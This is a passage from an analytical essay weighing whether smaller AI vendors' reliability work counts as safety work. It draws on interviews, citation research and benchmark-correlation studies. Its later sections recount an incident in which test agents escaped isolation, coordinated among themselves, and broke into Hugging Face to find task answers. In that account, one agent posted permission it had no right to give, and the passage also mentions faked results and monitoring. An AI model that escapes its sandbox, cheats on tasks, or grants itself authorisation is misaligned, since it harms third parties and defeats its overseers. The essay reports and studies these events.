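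In October he explained this view further on the radio station France Inter. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, he blamed faulty design and supervision for recent incidents in which agents had gone beyond their instructions. He argued that AI was still software and that operators could disconnect the machines it ran on. He said the main risk was that two or three companies might come to control a technology responsible for much of the world's economic growth.

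Mensch no longer relies on the claim that general AI is a religious idea. He accepts that agents sometimes escape their instructions, and disagrees with Amodei about whether better engineering can contain them. His argument about switching off machines is reasonable for a model on a company's own servers, but much weaker for an agent that has copied itself to other people's computers, which is the danger Amodei described. It also fails for downloaded copies of Mistral's own models.

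In June 2023 Aidan Gomez of Cohere called debates about human extinction an "absurd use of our time" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*). At a later Collision conference in Toronto he said AI would take "a while" to exceed human abilities across the board (Deschamps, *Cohere co-founder ‘skeptical’ of AI creating sci-fi doomsday scenarios*). By June 2026 he was warning about a different danger, the dependence of governments and companies on foreign AI providers. Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, linked this danger to the order against Anthropic.

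Gomez answered Amodei's essay the day after it appeared. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* he wrote that he did "not downplay the risks" and that AI needs guardrails. He named cyberattacks as a particular concern, because they were getting cheaper faster than defences were improving. He objected to the largest developers writing the rules and setting the pace, which he called a cartel. Two days later, he told an investment summit that the risks were real and that the solutions should come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). That week he also challenged doomsday predictions at the ALL IN conference (Kervin, 2026, *AI companies need to show their work*).

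Gomez supported the cartel charge by comparing Amodei's plan to the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the American securities regulator recognised three firms as official raters and published no criteria for how others could qualify. The companies they rated paid them, and they later gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities. The comparison is a good warning about evaluators who depend on the companies they evaluate. But it also supports using independent evaluators and letting new ones enter the field. Cohere could invite such evaluators in without waiting for its rivals or for a change in competition law.

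His co-founder Nick Frosst sees less risk. In BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric* (February 2026), he said that language models would not destroy humanity and that Cohere was not pursuing general AI. In Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (September 2026), he said that present technology would not lead to general AI "anytime soon". Frosst learned the field from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns of serious danger. He values Hinton's warnings but publicly disagrees with him. One of his reasons is that AI has automated the easy parts of programming, yet companies including Cohere keep hiring engineers. That is some evidence about jobs but weak evidence about catastrophe, because a model can be dangerous in a cyberattack without being able to replace an engineer.

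AI21's founders do not appear to have replied to Amodei. Their reported remarks in 2026 were mostly about the company's survival and its new business, so they don't show whether doubt about catastrophic risk affected AI21's choices.

Cohere and Mistral tend to stress the risks that their own products address. Both sell an alternative to dependence on American suppliers. Mensch worries about unsupervised agents, and Mistral sells monitoring. Gomez worries about cyberattacks, and two months after his essay Cohere completed its purchase of the security firm Aisle. The worries may still be sincere, since people often start companies to solve problems they believe in. Amodei has interests too. A slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Mensch makes this kind of argument about his American rivals, but it applies equally to a company that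 is behind and needs investors to believe it can catch up.

Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, expects general or even superhuman AI very soon, so doubt can't be the whole explanation there either. He may not think such a system will be dangerous, but he can't share Mensch's 2024 view that it is a religious fantasy.

### Waiting for the larger laboratories

A smaller company might also choose not to study dangerous capabilities because it expects them to appear first at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which would then find the problems and the remedies. No leader of the three companies appears to have given this reason in public. Magic came close to giving it with a policy that postponed full testing until its models reached a certain level. The Seoul commitments and the EU's computing threshold also reflect the idea, since both put the heaviest duties on the most advanced models.

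The leaders' statements about their own models make the explanation less likely. Mensch told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation would close the gap "very significantly". In October he claimed that Mistral Large 4, trained with a fraction of some competitors' computing power, beat some leading Chinese models on certain tests. If he believes this, he can't also expect the larger laboratories to encounter every danger long before Mistral does.

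Cohere's position is less clear. BetaKit described it as building smaller, specialised models for businesses instead of chasing the largest ones, which fits the idea of leaving dangerous capabilities to others. Yet when Cohere signed the merger agreement with Aleph Alpha, Gomez promised "frontier A.I. that's both powerful and secure". "Frontier" may be mostly marketing, but a customer could reasonably ask whether Cohere considers its models frontier models when it decides which tests to run.

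### Explanations that the cases cannot separate

Customer demand is the best-supported reason for the reliability work, and it also explains the emphasis on private deployment. It doesn't explain the lack of alignment research. Selling to businesses doesn't always prevent that research, since Anthropic does both. Lack of resources is a plausible reason for AI21, especially now, but not for Mistral since its last funding round. It is also a weak reason for having no written framework, since Magic wrote one with about two dozen people.

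Sincere doubt about the risk is much harder to separate from commercial interest. A company would spend its money on customers' problems whether its leaders thought catastrophe was science fiction or were privately worried but saw no buyer for alignment research. The worried leaders would have good reason to sound relaxed in public, so both kinds of company would give the same interviews and publish the same research.

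More interviews are unlikely to settle this, but other evidence could. Suppose several large banks required a published framework in their contracts. If Mistral produced a serious one within months, missing demand was probably the main obstacle. If it turned the contracts down or published only generalities, doubt would look more important. Internal budgets would also help, because a company that had considered and rejected an alignment team would probably have recorded why. A framework that Mistral wrote only because the EU required it would be less informative, since Mistral would obey the law under either explanation.

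Cohere faces a similar test. In his essay, Gomez calls for standards based on evidence and written with public involvement, and he says cyberattacks are a serious and growing danger. Cohere needs nobody's permission to measure how much its models help attackers and publish the results. If it does not do so, the public case for rules that bind everyone will remain stronger than the evidence that Cohere follows them.

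## Whether reliability work counts as safety work

Cohere, AI21 and Mistral have put most of their effort into safety if citations, abstention and private installation count as safety work, but very little if these are ordinary product quality. The origins of grounded generation give some support to counting it as safety work, though they don't settle the question. Some of the early research came from people who worried mainly about AI far more capable than anything the three companies sell.

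### Citations as a way to supervise a model

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll and copy out quotations, and it wrote its answers from those quotations. The team first trained it on about 6,000 examples of people doing the same task. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a reward model, which predicts the answer people will prefer. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model ranked highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, and to top-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent.

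The references were meant largely to help the people giving the feedback, who could judge whether the quotations supported each claim instead of researching it themselves. Nakano and colleagues expected this to make the feedback more accurate and more consistent. Their raters found subtle hallucinations hard to spot, which is a good reason to give raters help and also meant the team could not directly measure how often the model hallucinated.

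Alignment researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot easily check. The WebGPT team thanked Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, two alignment researchers, for suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, for suggesting work on factual inaccuracy.

DeepMind's version came a few months later in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). DeepMind trained GopherCite, a model that attached a quotation to each answer, and used software to force the quotation to match the source word for word. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The best versions passed both tests on 80 per cent of 115 factual questions and 67 per cent of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. When the system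 declined the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90 and 80 per cent. Much of the quality came from choosing among many drafts. On the factual questions, a single draft passed 50.4 per cent of the time, and the best of 64 passed 80 per cent of the time.

Menick and colleagues called citation only one part of a strategy for safety, because a document can support a claim that is false. GopherCite did not improve on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They also made no attempt to ensure that the quotation was the reason for the answer. The order in which the model writes explains why this matters:

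P(answer, quotation | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quotation | answer, question, documents)

GopherCite writes the answer first and then picks a quotation to go with it, so post-rationalised citations were a known possibility from the start. Wallat and colleagues later looked for them in Cohere's Command R+. GopherCite's reward model also received only the chosen quotation, not the rest of the document, so a quotation that omitted an inconvenient next sentence could score as well as a fair one. Nakano and colleagues had the same concern about WebGPT and suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, a method called debate.

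This history is good evidence that citations can help people supervise AI. But citations alone don't make a product oversight research, since a clerk who looks up the cap on hotel spending is only checking a hotel bill.

### Harm from false answers

A more direct argument is that false answers already hurt people. Engineers in aviation and medicine treat a part that fails unpredictably as a safety problem, and a language model that gives a nurse the wrong dose seems no different. An error rate that occasionally costs the bank €30 could kill someone in a hospital within a week. So reliability work is safety work where a mistake injures people, but a vendor can't claim this in general for a model that customers use for all kinds of tasks.

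The argument for counting reliability work as safety work is stronger for agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Faked results concern both fields, since a customer would see an invented test result as a quality defect and a researcher worried about loss of control would see it as a warning about deception.

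The best reply is that "safety" becomes useless as a term if it covers everything that can go wrong for a user. A spreadsheet error can ruin a company, but people don't call spreadsheet software a safety technology. This part of the dispute is about words, but there is also the factual question of whether work on everyday failures makes catastrophic ones less likely.

### Whether truthfulness improves by itself

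Reliability may also improve as models grow, without any special effort. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this for a wide range of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting a general improvement in ability as progress on safety. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risk.

They began by collecting the scores of 26 chat models, including several from Mistral, on 12 tests of general ability such as mathematics and common sense. From these scores they calculated the single direction along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation. A model's position along this direction is its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, using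 Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models are in the same order on both lists except that the third and fourth swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90 per cent. Ren and colleagues scored every test so that a higher result was safer. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models did worse.

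| Test | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Brier score | Accuracy and stated confidence together | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

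For the two confidence measures, the correlation is with accuracy on one large test instead of the capabilities score. For comparison, mathematics scores on the two main American college admission tests have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. TruthfulQA therefore ranks models much as a general ability test does, and its scores have a correlation of 83.1 per cent with the computing used in training. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem.

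The confidence measures show how a score can mislead. The Brier score adds the squared gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy to a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 60 per cent confidence, and another is right 95 per cent of the time but always reports 85:

honest about its limits: 0² + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240

more accurate: 0.10² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.058

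Lower is better, so the second model wins easily although its stated confidence is wrong. A vendor could advertise the result as better calibration.

These results are serious evidence against treating a high truthfulness score as safety progress, but weaker evidence against reliability work as a whole. The correlation compares only rankings, so it could be perfect even if the best model got a third of its answers wrong. A customer running a small model on its own server doesn't benefit from the accuracy of a giant one. A comparison between models also doesn't measure what a method adds to a given model. All the WebGPT models gave a larger share of truthful answers than the GPT-3 models on which OpenAI had built them, including those of the same size. Ren and colleagues accept that it is better to hold the model constant, but they say developers tend to stop doing so once a benchmark becomes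 popular.

Ren and colleagues also did not test grounded generation. TruthfulQA tests what a model has learned and gives it no documents. Faithfulness to a document may relate to capability differently, since Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did much better than its far more capable Gemini 3 Pro on Vectara's newer test. If that pattern held across many models, avoiding unsupported additions would pass Ren and colleagues' test for safety work, because scaling alone would not achieve it. Nobody appears to have published the correlation between faithfulness and capability. Reducing sycophancy already clearly passes. A bank employee who writes "The cap is €200, isn't it?" needs a model that disagrees if the figure is wrong, and in Ren and colleagues' results the more capable models of 2024 were more sycophantic.

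The study also poses a problem for some of the companies' critics, because excluding citations from safety work on these grounds would mean excluding a good deal of alignment research too. MT-Bench, which was a standard measure of alignment, failed the test nearly as badly as TruthfulQA. So did two question sets that researchers used to study scalable oversight, with correlations of 77.7 and 88.8 per cent.

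### What accurate answers leave out

Critics can still ask why anyone needs to call this safety work when customers already pay for accuracy. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow, rather than on those that will shrink.

The weak point in this argument is that customers pay for accuracy they can see. Liu and colleagues' judges gave their highest rating to YouChat, the search engine with the worst citations. A buyer can notice a wrong hotel cap but can't easily notice that a correct citation had no part in producing the answer, so the market probably supplies too little of the less visible kind of reliability. The market also undervalues harm to people outside the contract, such as the bank's customers. Critics may answer that liability law remedies this better than a research programme, and for harms of ordinary size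 they may well be right.

A harder objection is that an accurate model can still be dangerous. Ren and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, when a statement matches the world, from honesty, when it matches what the model represents as true. An agent could report, with perfect citations, that it had paid 40 invoices, but omit that it had changed its own permissions to do so. Each sentence would pass the audit described earlier, because citations don't show what an answer leaves out.

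Accuracy can also help people who intend harm. Mistral's Ministral became far better at answering harmful questions when given documents containing the answers. The correlation of −87.5 per cent for biological knowledge reflects the same problem more generally, since a model that knows more science also knows more of its dangerous parts.

Defenders of reliability work can fairly reply that nobody serious claims citations are enough. They can add that any plan for supervising powerful AI needs people to be able to check the AI's claims with little effort, and that a vendor that has learned to make this possible for contracts and policies has learned something useful. But they thereby accept that somebody must also work on what models conceal and whom they help, which Cohere, AI21 and Mistral mostly leave to others.

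### Leaving catastrophic risk to larger laboratories

Defenders of the three companies can argue that waiting for the larger laboratories to develop remedies is a sensible division of labour. This works only if the smaller company stays far enough behind the larger ones to have time to act, and if the remedies work on its products.

There are no published estimates of how far Cohere or Mistral trails in dangerous abilities, but there are several for the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese.

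| Estimate | What it measures | Months behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Cyberattack skills, most of the year | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6–7 |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models and concluded that the gap on cyberattacks had narrowed. The October figure is for GLM-5.3, a later model in the same family as GLM-5.2, and comes from *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the general gap at three months, and in May 2026 it put the gap at four, so the narrowing on cyberattacks may not be part of a wider trend.

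These estimates of the gap may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared public and private benchmarks and suggested that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objected that a single number doesn't show which abilities open models lack. An open model may match a closed one on a standard exam but fail at long, difficult tasks. For example, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the strongest open-weight model in joint British and American tests of offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models.

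Even on the longer estimates, there isn't much time. In July 2026 an internal OpenAI model took the lead in breaking into another company's servers (described below). If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one of similar skill would appear between November 2026 and February 2027. If the lag were twice as long, it would appear between March and September 2027. These dates are rough, because the estimates compare released models and OpenAI never released this one. A vendor that trails the best open models by another six months could have six more months. That is enough time to write a framework and choose some tests, but hardly enough to build a research team from nothing. Mensch's prediction that Mistral's next models will close most of the gap also counts against the defence.

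The defence is stronger when it rests on how little uplift a weaker model provides. Kimi K3 helped the testers with offensive work without resisting, so an attacker who can download it has little reason to choose Cohere or Mistral. This is a good argument about a particular model at a particular time, but a much worse policy, because every developer just behind the leader could use it, and then no developer of open models would have to test anything. It also doesn't apply to a model that is the best at something, or to customers who choose a European or Canadian supplier to avoid Chinese models.

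The remedies carry over only in part to open models. OpenAI protects its commercial products with instructions to the model, classifiers, automatic review of an agent's actions, and monitors that scan the model's written reasoning. These run outside the model, on OpenAI's machines, so someone who downloads an open model gets none of them. AISI found that people can easily bypass the safeguards of open models because nobody controls access, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Refusal training carries over because it is in the weights, but only until somebody removes it.

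Knowledge carries over much better. When a large laboratory publishes a test or an account of a failure, Cohere and Mistral can use it for free. It is reasonable for three small companies to rely on this research instead of each rediscovering how agents cheat. But that is a poor excuse for releasing their own models untested or unprotected, because no larger laboratory will test or protect those models for them.

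### The attack on Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 are the best available test of which practices matter. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The disclosure reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

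OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found flaws in a shared service that let them exchange messages and reach the internet. They then searched for solutions to the tasks, first on another company's cloud platform and then in Hugging Face's systems. Some agents refused to take part. Another hesitated over whether the attack was authorised, then went ahead after a different agent posted permission it had no right to give.

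Two of OpenAI's findings are directly relevant to reliability work. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that could not succeed rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods.

Some agents were also wrong about the scoring. Most already had the right string, which they had obtained by cheating, but some had concluded from ExploitGym's published paper and code that they would also have to show they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. These agents relied on a genuine document that did not describe the system they were in, which is the same mistake as quoting the 2024 travel policy for a trip in 2026. A citation to that document would have passed every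 check that the source supports the claim.

The table applies the practices covered so far to this case. The judgements are estimates, and only the one on reviewing actions is based on a direct test.

| Practice | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Inline citations | None, since the mistaken belief had a real source |
| Training a model to abstain | Possibly large, if it extends from questions to tasks |
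| A guard model that checks text for harmful content | Small, because the test legitimately asked for attacks on software |
| Automatic review of an agent's actions | Large, since OpenAI's reviewer flagged many of them afterwards |
| A fully isolated network | Would have protected Hugging Face, but not the operator's own systems |
| Comparing a model with its predecessor before release | None, because the damage happened during testing |
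| A capable model that the victim can run privately | Helped Hugging Face to investigate |

Abstention is the most interesting entry for the three vendors. OpenAI responded to the attack by expanding training that rewards a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. This closely resembles Kalai and colleagues' proposal to stop penalising "I don't know", and AI21's field for marking a question as unanswerable. The engineering that keeps a chatbot from inventing a travel policy and the alignment work that keeps an agent within bounds share a goal here, but it is still unclear whether they share a method. A chatbot can decline a question in one step, whereas an agent may have to decide to stop after hours of work in which each small step looked reasonable.

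The attack also provides the strongest safety argument for private deployment. Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days, without sending any stolen credentials to an outside company. Hugging Face advised defenders to have such a model ready in advance, but added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Cohere and Mistral sell models that customers can run privately in this way. But nobody has published a test of whether their models could have done this analysis, and a model that doesn't refuse to analyse an attack may also help carry one out.

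Mensch blamed recent agent incidents on faulty design and supervision, and OpenAI's findings support much of what he said. OpenAI had not applied its commercial safeguards to these tests. In a later experiment, its standard product instructions and software cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Had its monitors been running, they would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Safeguards could also leave some attacks. If an unprotected agent attacked something in one run in 20, a hundredfold drop would leave one in 2,000, or five attacks a day for a company with 10,000 daily runs.

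OpenAI's account deserves some caution, because Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several signals. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of May and June therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

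The WebGPT team anticipated something like this in 2021. They wrote that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model stumbled on it. They judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low but argued that the burden of proof should rise as models improved. So the researchers who helped invent cited answers saw accuracy and control as related problems, but did not expect solving one to solve the other.

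### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

If both sides replaced "safety" with "reliability" and "catastrophic risk", they would no longer argue over whether stating a hotel cap correctly is a safety achievement. But the "safety" label can still do harm. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies use it for public relations and researchers use it to win grants, so it can affect where money and attention go. A regulator who accepts a low hallucination rate as proof of safety may never ask for a test of a model's cyberattack skills.

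Several disagreements would remain after the change of vocabulary because they are about facts. Researchers could use existing scores and the method in *Safetywashing* to calculate whether faithfulness to documents rises with general ability. AISI and Epoch AI will have new estimates of the lag as new models appear.

Other disagreements are about priorities, and no experiment will settle them. Two people could agree about every result in this section and still divide a research budget differently. If an AI catastrophe that would kill a million people had a one in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss would be 100 lives a year. At one in a million, it would be one life a year. Nobody can measure which probability is closer to the truth. Cohere in effect gives such estimates no weight in its release tests, while Amodei gives them a great deal.

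The most useful experiment for the three companies would be to train a model to decline questions that its documents don't answer, then give it impossible agent tasks and count how often it stops. If it stopped more often than an otherwise identical model without that training, their reliability work would have a measurable effect on the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack. If the training made no difference, the claim that reliability and control are one subject would look much weaker. The experiment doesn't require a large laboratory, because Cohere has already published the weights of Command A+ and impossible tasks are easy to write.
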